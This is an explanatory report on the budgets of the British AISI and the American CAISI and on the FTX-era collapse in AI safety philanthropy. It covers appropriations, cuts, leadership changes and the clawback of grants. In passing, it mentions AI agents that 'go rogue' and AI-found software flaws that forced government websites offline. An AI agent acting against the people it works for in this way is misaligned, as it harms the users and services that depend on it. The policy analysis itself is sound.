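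Even so, the plan helped the institute by covering several years. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), a lobby group for research, notes in its *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) that this was DSIT's first multi-year budget since 2022, and that such budgets give more security and make planning easier. A director who expects a 9% cut and then level funding can leave a few posts empty and offer everyone else a long contract, which wouldn't be safe with a larger budget that comes one year at a time.

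However, DSIT, like UKRI, warned that its figures are only a guide. The department may move money between years, take it from programmes that underspend, and cut investments that fall short of expectations to put more into others. These movements can be far larger than AISI's whole budget. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* moved £180 million for EU programmes into later years. It also cut the capital budget for the department's central functions from £125.2 million to £22.0 million, because DSIT had finished its internal planning only after giving Parliament the first figures. AISI's £240 million is about 0.4% of DSIT's research budget for the four years, so a small adjustment elsewhere in the department could double the institute's income or eliminate it.

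The last year of the plan is also the least certain. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set day-to-day budgets only up to 2028-29, so any AISI costs that DSIT does not class as research have no budget in the final year. Reeves also planned a spending review every two years, so the next one, in 2027, could replace the later figures before the institute receives the money.

### The extra £120 million

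Ministers changed the plan after a year. On 24 October 2026 the Treasury announced another £120 million for AISI, and four days later the chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in the Budget. Healey had replaced Reeves, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) notes that this was his first Budget. AISI had now received money under three chancellors from two parties.

The official reason was to keep Britain at the forefront of understanding what AI can do and how it could cause harm. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the institute will test new systems and develop technical standards. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) quotes the Budget as saying that "the risks increase as AI becomes more capable and widely deployed".

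Recent events had made that argument much more persuasive. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the money with security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had taken websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. The shutdowns temporarily disabled 32 government services in Britain, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. Officials had presumably settled the £120 million before the websites went down, but the earlier incidents had been in the news for months. Alarm contributed so much to this increase that it could be hard to repeat in a year with fewer incidents.

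It is not quite certain that all of the money is new. The Treasury calls it "additional". techUK, which had asked for more AISI funding in its own Budget submission, also counts the AI security spending as new, but says the government repackaged the money for quantum technology. That is an industry group's reading, but it shows that techUK was looking for relabelled money and did not find it here. Part of the increase could still disappear later, without any minister having to announce a cut, if DSIT trimmed the £60 million a year it had already planned.

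The Treasury also did not say how many years the £120 million has to last, although in the same release it spread £23 million for an institute on the economics of AI over three years. The number of years greatly affects how steady the funding is, so the next table adds the money to the October 2025 plan in four ways, spreading it evenly over the years in the first column. The largest fall is measured in cash terms over 2025-26 to 2029-30.

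| Years that share the £120m | Yearly budget in those years | Budget in 2029-30 | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-27 to 2029-30 | £90m | £90m | none |
| 2027-28 to 2029-30 | £100m | £100m | 9% |
| 2027-28 and 2028-29 | £120m | £60m | 50% |
| 2027-28 only | £180m | £60m | 67% |

The second row looks most likely, because it starts with the first full financial year after the Budget and ends with DSIT's existing plan. Under it, the institute would have £100 million in 2029-30, worth about £92 million in 2025-26 prices at 2% inflation, or 40% more than it had before the cut. In every row, the four-year total rises from £240 million to £360 million, an average of £90 million a year. But in the bottom two rows, the institute would have to hire quickly and then lose many of the same people.

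AISI also now shares public funding for AI security with more organisations. techUK counts over £415 million for AI security in the Budget package, of which AISI received less than 30%. A new biosecurity programme got £165 million, including £100 million for a laboratory that OpenAI and Anthropic will support with credits for their models. Another £40 million will set up a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, go rogue. Both subjects overlap with work that AISI has done since 2023. The new bodies could become useful partners. But under the 2023 promise, AISI already had to keep proving that it was needed, and the overlap could lead a future chancellor to ask why Britain pays several teams to study similar dangers.

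### Notice, recovery and staff

By the measures set out earlier, AISI's largest funding fall so far is 9%, between 2025-26 and 2026-27. That is a fall in planned money, and the accounts may show a different figure if DSIT moves funds before March 2027. The series only starts in 2025-26. The cancelled computing projects lost 100% of the funding the previous government had announced.

DSIT gave AISI decent notice by publishing the £60 million figure five months before the financial year began in April 2026, and anyone could have estimated it nearly ten months ahead by dividing the June total by four. That is long enough to let some fixed-term contracts expire instead of dismissing people. The researchers waiting for the Edinburgh machine had hardly any notice, because the government announced the cancellation within a month of taking office.

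How soon AISI's funding recovers depends on when the £120 million starts. If the money arrives in April 2027, AISI's funding will pass its old level in the second year after the peak. Without the increase, it would not have recovered before 2030. Edinburgh was promised most of its money back within a year, but the new pledge is for "up to" £750 million, so it could receive less.

The Treasury's description of the institute's purpose in October 2026 is close to DSIT's in November 2023. In both, AISI tests the most advanced models, does its own research and shares what it learns. The main change is the loss of work on bias, which other parts of DSIT may or may not have taken up.

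Staff continuity is the hardest of the five to judge. Ian Hogarth, the most senior outside appointment, chaired the taskforce and then the institute, and stayed on through the election and Kyle's renaming of the institute. AISI named Jade Leung chief technology officer in the spring of 2024, and three months after Labour took office its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, was publicly explaining why he had joined. This suggests that the change of government did not drive out the leadership. The leadership's continuity is little evidence about the rest of the staff, because a growing team can lose half its original members and still report a higher headcount every year. Measuring turnover would require knowing how many of the 30 or so researchers of May 2024 still work there.

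## American public funding since 2023

Congress has given CAISI and its predecessor a steady $10 million or so a year since fiscal 2024, but much else has changed. The president tried to cut the budget of NIST, the centre's parent agency, by more than a quarter. Congress raised it by 60% instead, yet NIST's own laboratories ended up with slightly less. CAISI went through two directors within a few months of 2026.

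### Ten million dollars a year

Several sums appear in discussions of CAISI's funding, and they measure different things.

| Sum | What it would pay for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI in fiscal 2026 | the most that Congress allowed |
| $11 million | CAISI's current level, as NIST counts it | starting point for the 2027 request |
| $15 million | CAISI in 2026, including half of a two-year loan | partly temporary |
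| $20 million | CAISI in each year from 2027 to 2032 | proposal in a House bill |
| $27 million or $28 million | CAISI in 2027 | the president's request |
| $55 million | all of NIST's AI research in 2026 | the least that Congress told NIST to spend |
| $100 million | CAISI in each year | proposal that its sponsor withdrew |

In the statement that accompanied the 2026 appropriation, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, with "up to" $10 million for CAISI. Members of the House gave the same split when they asked for more money in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Because the two figures appear in the same passage, the $55 million is easily mistaken for CAISI's budget, but CAISI could have at most 18% of the total. Congress also set no minimum for CAISI, so NIST could have spent $5 million on it and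 $50 million on other AI research and still have done what Congress asked.

NIST puts CAISI's current funding at $11 million, $1 million more than the amount in Congress's statement, and doesn't explain the difference. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* also lists $56.0 million for all AI work in 2026, again $1 million more than in Congress's statement. NIST may have added $1 million to its AI work and given it to CAISI.

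NIST's submission puts CAISI's 2027 funding at $27 million, $16 million more than the existing $11 million, while Gates and Szakal's slides show $28.0 million. The difference comes from an inflation adjustment. NIST's AI funding as a whole would rise by $17.0 million, but $0.9 million of that only covers higher costs in existing AI programmes, and Gates and Szakal seem to count the full increase as CAISI's. The $27 million figure is the better guide to how much new work CAISI could do.

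NIST would spend $11 million of the increase on rapid tests of American and foreign models, and $5 million on research and published evaluations. It would create 34 posts, mostly for researchers, engineers and evaluators on salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000. Pay and benefits would take less than a third of the new money, and most of the rest would go on contracts, equipment and services. Hiring could still be the hardest part. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that people with these skills could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop. He wanted CAISI to be able to recruit them for "tours of duty", which would bring in good people but also mean that staff regularly leave.

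Transformer reports that CAISI is supplementing its appropriation with a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for updating government technology. The loan is split across two years and brings CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million. If Congress keeps the appropriation at $10 million and nothing replaces the loan, CAISI's funding will fall by a third.

NIST's spending on AI has also varied far more than its appropriations. In fiscal 2025 NIST had $51.0 million for AI but committed only $38.2 million of it to salaries, contracts, grants and other costs, a quarter less than was available. The laboratories as a whole committed an amount equal to 98% of their appropriation. NIST could carry unused money forward, and it planned to commit $70.0 million to AI in 2026. Under those plans, its AI commitments would rise 83% while the appropriation rose 10%. NIST doesn't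 explain why it left so much uncommitted in 2025, and it doesn't separate CAISI from its other AI work. But agencies that are losing staff or cannot hire often underspend, and NIST had fewer posts to fill the following year.

CAISI is much smaller than its British counterpart, AISI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer says AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The two ratios are consistent if the Associated Press counted only the $10 million appropriation and Transformer also counted the loan, since both then imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The gap will probably grow. If the Treasury spreads AISI's extra £120 million over the three years from April 2027, CAISI's present appropriation would equal roughly one-thirteenth of AISI's budget,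 and even the full $27 million would equal only about a fifth.

The difference may already affect the work. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported flaws privately, and the companies choose what to publish, so this is weak evidence about the quality of its researchers, but it does suggest that a steady budget can still be too small for the job.

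### A bigger NIST with smaller laboratories

The administration asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by $325 million in fiscal 2026, from $1,157.0 million to about $832 million. According to MeriTalk, it justified the cut by saying that NIST had funded awards for teaching materials that promoted a "radical climate agenda". A House subcommittee rejected the cut and proposed an increase of nearly $123 million. In January 2026, Congress reached a final deal with an even larger total increase.

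| Millions of dollars | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories, including AI | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Projects added by members of Congress | 0.0 | 663.2 | 0.0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

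Projects requested by individual members of Congress account for nearly all of the 2026 increase in NIST's budget. These are one-off awards, often to outside institutions in a member's state or district, and NIST cannot use them to pay its own AI researchers. Without them, NIST's budget rose by 2%. Funding for building repairs rose by $40.2 million, while funding for the laboratories fell by $13.3 million, or 1.6%.

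The Senate Appropriations Committee presented the deal as a victory for research. According to its summary, the bill rejected a $150 million cut to NIST's research and standards work and provided $1.25 billion to spur advances in fields such as AI and quantum science. But $405.3 million of that was for members' projects. Although Congress protected the laboratories from the cut the president wanted, they still had less money than the year before.

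The 2027 request would cut NIST's total funding by 54%, but two-thirds of that drop comes from one-off awards that were due to end anyway. NIST's laboratories would lose 14%, which is still a serious cut. AI is the only laboratory programme that would get an increase. NIST would cut quantum science by 32%, biotechnology by 35%, and fundamental research on measurement by more than $50 million.

CAISI could therefore grow while NIST, its host agency, shrinks. The administration evidently sees AI testing as a priority, which helps CAISI in the short run. But the centre is supposed to develop guidelines with other parts of NIST, and it relies on the agency's reputation for careful measurement. If such cuts continue for a few more years, CAISI could have plenty of evaluators but fewer NIST colleagues who know how to check whether an evaluation is valid.

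### Waiting for the 2027 appropriation

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) sent its bill to the full House on 15 May 2026. The committee's Democrats say the bill would cut the laboratories' funding by $119 million from its current level.

The Senate was far slower than the House: the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) dated its draft 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year had started. The committee's summary of the draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, puts NIST at $1.1 billion and names AI among the fields the money should support, but gives no figure for CAISI. The total is little guide to CAISI's share, which Congress set in the accompanying statement in 2026. In mid-November the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when it would debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B,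 Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

NIST depends on a continuing resolution that President Trump signed on 2 September and that expires on 11 December. By 30 November the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The main dispute is over Democrats' effort to stop the administration from using the money for offensive operations against Iran. Henderson (2026), in *Government Shutdown Talks Stall Over Iran War Funding Limits*, reported on 4 December that the two sides still had no agreement and that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, wanted to publish a text that weekend.

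Another stopgap is the most likely result. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quotes Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate committee, as expecting one "until sometime in February or March". The administration has reportedly suggested 31 March, while some Democrats would prefer February, when their party will control both chambers.

A stopgap would keep CAISI's budget flat and delay the increase unless Congress made an exception. The White House has requested several exceptions. Rosenberg (2026), in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*, describes requests for missile defence, the return to the moon, firefighting and disease surveillance, but mentions none for CAISI.

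The delay would reduce the work CAISI's new staff could do in fiscal 2027. NIST's request is based on the 34 new posts being empty for a quarter of the year on average, which leaves about 25 person-years of work. If the stopgap runs to 31 March and CAISI cannot fill any of the posts until it ends, it would get at most 17 person-years. The actual figure would be lower, since CAISI would still have to advertise the jobs and vet the applicants. Even if Congress granted the full $27 million in April, CAISI would have only six months to start a year's worth of new work.

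If talks fail, NIST would face a shutdown. Democrats have forced three shutdowns since Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Congress struggles to avert US shutdown as Iran war divides lawmakers* (2026). One of them concerned the Department of Homeland Security, so not every shutdown threatens CAISI. A shutdown that closed the centre for a month would not change its $10 million appropriation.

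### Who runs CAISI

Early in 2025 the new administration dismissed many federal employees who were still in their probationary period, usually the first year or two in a job. Such cuts are particularly dangerous for a new institute, because most of its staff are recent hires. The probationary period applies even to experienced evaluators who join the government from AI companies.

NIST's budget submission lists 2,675 laboratory posts in fiscal 2025 and 2,450 in fiscal 2026, a fall of 8%. More than half of the lost posts were in the core measurement programme, while AI gained 12 posts, bringing its total to 93. Because the figures count posts, they don't distinguish dismissals from resignations, and they would be the same even if NIST had replaced its entire AI staff. They also don't show dismissals that officials threatened and then dropped, though such a threat can easily persuade someone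 with a better-paid offer to leave.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The White House removed Collin Burns as director after four days in April 2026. Transformer says this was partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director, according to the Associated Press.

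Control of CAISI has also been moving towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information, said on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. They would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. Two former government officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

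A White House official told The Information that the move was necessary because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some people hope it will bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Critics worry that political staff could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Both groups could be right, since officials who work near the president have more influence on decisions but less freedom to contradict him.

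Some technical staff have stayed, though the Associated Press mentions departures without giving a number. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined under the Biden administration, was still head of AI safety in the summer of 2026. Two sources told Transformer that the centre was still testing frontier models, as it had from the start.

### What CAISI does and what it may publish

The centre was renamed CAISI in June 2025 but would continue to operate within NIST, according to the slides that announced the change to outside advisers (NIST, 2025). Its instructions changed more, because Lutnick added the task of defending American companies against foreign regulation.

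CAISI was renamed again in the autumn of 2026, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had signed an order in September that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists much the same tasks that Lutnick had given the centre in 2025. The Pentagon's AI office changed its name under the same order, so the new name is probably weak evidence of the centre's purpose.

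The restrictions on publishing matter more. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In November the Associated Press also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun to ask why.

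Neither report is quite right. NIST (2026) released CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July, after the reported halt. It examines a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI judged the model probably the most capable of its kind at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from December 2025. Since its latest renaming, the centre has also issued guidance on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing, according to NIST's list of AI updates.

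The halt may have lasted only a few weeks or covered only American models. The second explanation fits the public record rather well, because CAISI's April assessment also covered a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. If it is correct, CAISI still tells the public about the weaknesses of foreign systems but keeps what it learns about American ones inside the government. Officials could still use those findings, and there are good reasons not to publish instructions for an attack. But outside researchers would find it much harder to check the centre's methods, and the public would have to rely more on the companies' own claims.

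The administration's own budget request is hard to reconcile with any halt. In the spring NIST asked for $5 million to research and publish evaluations of frontier models. It set a target of eight published reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without it, rising to twelve with it and five without it by 2029. These targets would give Congress a simple way to check whether this work continues, provided that somebody counts the reports and looks at which models they cover.

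### How the five tests judge a flat budget

CAISI does better than AISI when measured by largest fall in funding, because its appropriation has not fallen, while DSIT planned a 9% cut for AISI. But AISI's leaders knew their likely budget years ahead and then got a large increase, whereas CAISI's staff had to wait each year for Congress to approve the same sum. At 3% inflation, $10 million in fiscal 2026 buys about 6% less than it did in 2024, and the models that CAISI tests became far more capable over that period.

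Funding for the laboratories fell by 1.6% and has not recovered. Under the House bill, it would be 15% lower in 2027 than in 2025. The president published his request months before the fiscal year began, so the laboratories had plenty of notice. But Burns could have had at most a few days' notice of his removal, and researchers whose reports were held back in June may have had none.

CAISI's record on the test of purpose is mixed. It still examines dangerous capabilities, the most important part of its original work, and the 2027 request would expand this. But its public role has shrunk, and it now has a duty to promote American technology, which could conflict with frank criticism of American companies. CAISI fails the staffing test at the level of director and gives too little information to judge the rest of its staff. A donor would see almost none of this in the appropriations alone.

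### The bill to write CAISI into law

The House science committee unanimously approved Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, on 25 June 2026. According to Roll Call, Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the yearly sum from $20 million to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre would need. He also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire.

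Transformer gives a more procedural reason for the modest sum. Its sources said that a House rule prevented the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, seemed to allude to something similar when he said that the funding level should not "undermine future progress on the bill". A month later Obernolte told Kratsios that the right amount would be closer to $100 million.

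Even a $100 million authorisation would not have given CAISI any money, because the appropriations committees would still have to weigh the centre against the space programme, the FBI and the census, which share the same spending bill. Authorisations and appropriations are only loosely connected. For 2027, H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million, the president has asked for $27 million, and under the stopgap CAISI is getting money at a rate of about $10 million a year.

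The bill's protection against abolition is worth having, but the administration has so far kept the centre and asked for more money for it. A law would need to do more to prevent a repeat of the events of 2026. It could, for instance, give the director a fixed term, require CAISI to publish its assessments within a set time, or require the administration to tell Congress before it moves senior staff elsewhere.

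H.R. 9363 also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST, either for another part of the Commerce Department or to become a separate agency within it. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and national security experience. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, so its leaders will sometimes have reasons to play down a danger that CAISI finds. A move could ease that conflict, but it would disrupt the staff again, and the centre could lose the reputation for neutrality that it gets from being part of NIST.

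The current bill will lapse if it has not become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Zoe Lofgren, the Democrat who said she would have voted for the $100 million amendment, is expected to lead the science committee, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026). She could bring back a stronger version with support from both parties. She would still have to persuade appropriators to fund it and the president, who has moved control of CAISI closer to himself, to sign it.

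## What happened when donors lost their wealth

Neither the British nor the American government has yet cut its AI institute's budget by more than a tenth. Private funding had a far worse shock in November 2022, when the FTX cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt and a large new funder of AI safety collapsed with it. The field's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was already getting poorer because Meta's share price had dropped.

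### A fund in a hurry

The FTX Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund* (FTX Future Fund, 2022) set out a plan to give away at least $100 million that year, and in principle up to $1 billion. Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, supplied most of the money. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made large contributions, but all three worked for FTX or its sister trading firm, so having four donors gave grantees no real protection.

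Nick Beckstead led a staff of four, later five, who tried several ways of giving money away quickly. An open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks. The fund also gave more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and typically reviewed their choices within 72 hours. Staff found the remaining grants themselves. In its first public update, in June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The table shows the AI grants separately. The AI figures for staff choices are the total minus the other two routes, and the sums don't quite add up because of rounding.

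| Route | All grants and investments | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31m | 60 | $11m |
| Open call | 69 | $27m | 15 | $5m |
| Staff choices | 25 | $73m | 1 | about $4m |
| All routes | 262 | $132m | 76 | $20m |

AI received 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money, because most AI grants were small and came through regrantors. The larger ones included $1.5 million for theoretical research at Cornell University and up to $490,000 for a summer course for as many as 100 students. The fund also made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer research, mainly on AI safety. People with grants of that size seldom have savings or a second funder. The regranting programme was a six-month trial that staff planned to review in the autumn, so many AI grantees could not have counted on a renewal even if FTX had been solvent.

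Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reports that the fund had awarded $160 million by September. If AI's share stayed at 15%, AI received $24 million of that. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* says $30 million was earmarked for AI safety. Neither figure includes the $500 million that went to Anthropic, which was an investment, not a grant.

### Promises without a payer

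The Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November 2022, according to Fortune (2022), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The team's open letter warned that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". The resignations left grantees with nobody to ask about their money, whereas a government department that loses its minister still has officials who can process payments.

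Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* cites an unnamed person familiar with the fund who said about $90 million of promised grants would never arrive. The fund had awarded $160 million by September, which suggests that it paid about $70 million, or 44%. The true figure could be higher, since the fund probably kept making awards in September and October. If AI grants were paid at the same rate as the rest, about $10.5 million of the $24 million reached recipients and $13.5 million did not.

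*Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Reuters, 2023) describes the effect on one student. Korbinian Kettnaker had won $158,000 for a four-year doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge. He started in October 2022, before the money arrived, expecting it in time for his first bill. After FTX collapsed, his college gave him until 31 January to find another funder. He couldn't, and he left on 1 February, 12 weeks after the FTX fund's staff resigned.

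Larger organisations could absorb the loss more easily. The news organisation ProPublica had received the first part of a $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation and was due two more payments, in April 2023 and April 2024. When the foundation paused those payments, ProPublica's leaders told staff that they would use other money to continue the work. According to Kahn, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had received $13.9 million from the Future Fund, had already named "loss of major donors" as a significant risk in its regulatory filings.

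At least two organisations protected themselves by checking the donor carefully. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, turned down $7.5 million after making its checks, and the research organisation MITRE declined $485,000. Neither would tell Bloomberg why. But Sequoia Capital and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan had looked at FTX with far greater resources and invested anyway. A small research group could hardly have expected to do better than those investors, and a student deciding whether to start a doctorate had no chance of doing so.

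### How a bankruptcy reaches money already given

Grantees who had received their money in full then had to worry about clawback, the recovery of money a company paid out before it filed for bankruptcy. In the United States, a bankrupt company's assets form an estate that its new managers run for the benefit of creditors, who in FTX's case were mainly customers unable to withdraw their deposits. The managers can try to recover some of the earlier payments. For a grantee, the process goes roughly as follows.

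1. The managers trace which company made the payment, because their claims mainly concern money from companies in the bankruptcy. FTX made this confusing, since a grant from the Future Fund could arrive from an unfamiliar company. 1Day Sooner, a charity that works on vaccines, received $25,000 from North Dimension, one of more than 130 bankrupt entities.

2. They check whether the payment fell within the 90 days before the filing, which for FTX meant from mid-August 2022. If so, they may bring a preference claim. The rule exists to stop a failing company from paying its favourite creditors ahead of everyone else, and it does not require any dishonesty. It fits grants rather awkwardly, because a gift normally doesn't pay off a debt, though a signed promise to give money might count as one.

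3. For payments up to two years before the filing, they may bring a fraudulent conveyance claim. They can argue that the company moved the money in order to cheat its creditors. Alternatively, they can show that the company was insolvent, or became insolvent through the payment, and did not get "reasonably equivalent" value in return. The Future Fund existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within this period.

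4. They write to the recipient, who can pay, negotiate a settlement or fight the claim in court. The managers had two years from the bankruptcy to bring a case.

Under the test of equivalent value, a charity that did nothing wrong can still owe money. If an insolvent company buys computers worth $1 million for $1 million, its creditors are no worse off, because the managers can sell the computers. If it gives $1 million to a charity, it gets nothing it can sell, so the creditors lose $1 million. Good faith generally protects recipients only up to the value they gave in return, and a published paper on AI safety was worth almost nothing to FTX's creditors, however useful it was to others. *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation*, an explainer from the weeks after the collapse, notes that such claims are harder to prove and less common than preference claims, and tend to target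 large or irregular payments.

A claim could also extend to people who had received the money from a grantee. An organisation that had used its grant to fund fellowships therefore had to consider its fellows' finances as well as its own.

### Who repaid

On 5 February 2023, FTX's new management asked people who had received money from the bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month and threatened legal action against those who refused. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Reuters that about a dozen Future Fund recipients, whose grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had yet received a formal demand, and many planned to wait.

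Molly, who follows the FTX case for Open Philanthropy's legal team, quotes the findings of an independent court-appointed examiner from 2024 in *FTX Examiner Report*. The estate's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 charitable donations from the FTX group. They pursued the largest first and concluded that the smallest were not worth the cost of recovery. By then the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court. That total covers donations from the whole FTX group, including many unrelated to the Future Fund, although it happens to match the rough estimate of what the fund paid out. Molly also knew of many grantees with less than $50,000 who had received letters during the process.

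The largest settlement in the circles around AI safety was with Effective Ventures, which housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and several other projects. According to *EV updates*, Effective Ventures' British and American charities together repaid $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. *habryka's quick takes* quotes the Charity Commission as putting the British share at $4,246,503, which leaves $22,540,000 for the American charity. The charities repaid the money even though a law firm that Effective Ventures commissioned found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. The money came partly from unspent FTX funds and partly from donors who knew they were paying for a settlement, so other donors did not have to worry that their gifts would go to the creditors.

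Effective Ventures then decided to spin off its projects as separate legal entities over the next one to two years, partly because the events of 2022 had made the drawbacks of a shared structure much clearer. A claim against one charity threatens all the projects that share its bank account, even those that never took FTX money.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, had received $1.25 million from FTX and still had most of it. It set the money aside on the grounds that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Alignment Research Center's *Funding from FTX* calls this decision easy for an organisation with unspent money and other willing supporters, but harder for groups that had already spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started. In 2024 the centre returned the grant, less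 its legal and administrative costs. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists a new grant of the same amount in November 2022, so the centre had replaced the money within weeks and lost very little.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, resisted for longer. According to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*, FTX's managers told the court in October 2023 that they wanted documents about payments the center had received between May and September 2022, and that it had rejected their request. Almost a year after FTX's collapse, the two sides had not yet reached the question of repayment.

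Other recipients chose to return the money. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers, returned all its FTX funds. Stanford promised to return all of its FTX gifts, which allegedly totaled $5.5 million (Pollard and Randles, 2023, *Stanford University will return ‘entirety’ of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million*). The University of Toronto was preparing to return almost $500,000 (The Logic, *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*).

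The American deadline for new claims passed in November 2024. A comment under *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* points out that other countries may allow more time, and gives New Zealand's limit as six years. Some recipients may therefore have kept money in reserve until well after their projects had finished.

### The fall in Meta's shares

Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value during 2022. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had made his fortune from those shares, and his foundation, Good Ventures, supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. In November 2022 Kahn estimated his fortune at $6.8 billion. That estimate is rough and may leave out assets he had already given to the foundation, so it is a poor measure of what Open Philanthropy could spend. But Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, confirmed in *Some comments on recent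 FTX-related events* that its available capital had fallen over the year.

In the same post he announced a pause on most new commitments to what Open Philanthropy called "longtermist" work, meant to protect humanity's long-run future. The pause covered AI risk, pandemics and the growth of the effective altruism community. Staff could still make urgent grants, particularly small ones, if they were confident the grants would meet a higher standard. Karnofsky expected to know more within about a month. On 30 January, Karnofsky (2023) announced the end of the pause in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* and said it had stopped applying about a month earlier. It had therefore lasted less than two months, but some applicants presumably believed for another month that it was still in force.

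During the pause, Open Philanthropy's staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some of the FTX donors' grants. They ranked one grant above another if they would have chosen it over the other. They then divided the list into tiers and calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier. Karnofsky told grantmakers to accept anything at least as good as tier 4, and to accept tier 5 grants only under certain conditions, such as when they would take little time to investigate.

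About 40% of the money from the previous 18 months would have met the tier 4 standard, and about 70% would have met tier 5. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have qualified under the new rules. Yet he expected total longtermist funding to be "flat or up in the coming years". Many more good projects, including those that FTX had dropped, were now competing for the same money, so an existing grantee could lose its funding even if the total did not fall.

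The total could stay level because Open Philanthropy was spending well below what it could afford. Its staff calculated how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. Choosing 50 years instead of 20 lowers the annual amount by only about a third. A foundation that earns 5% a year after inflation can spend about 8.0% of its starting capital each year for 20 years, or about 5.5% for 50. Under the new guidance, Open Philanthropy could roughly double its longtermist spending and still have enough for 20 years. Its capital could therefore have halved again and still supported the existing level of spending for about two decades.

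### Replacing the lost grants

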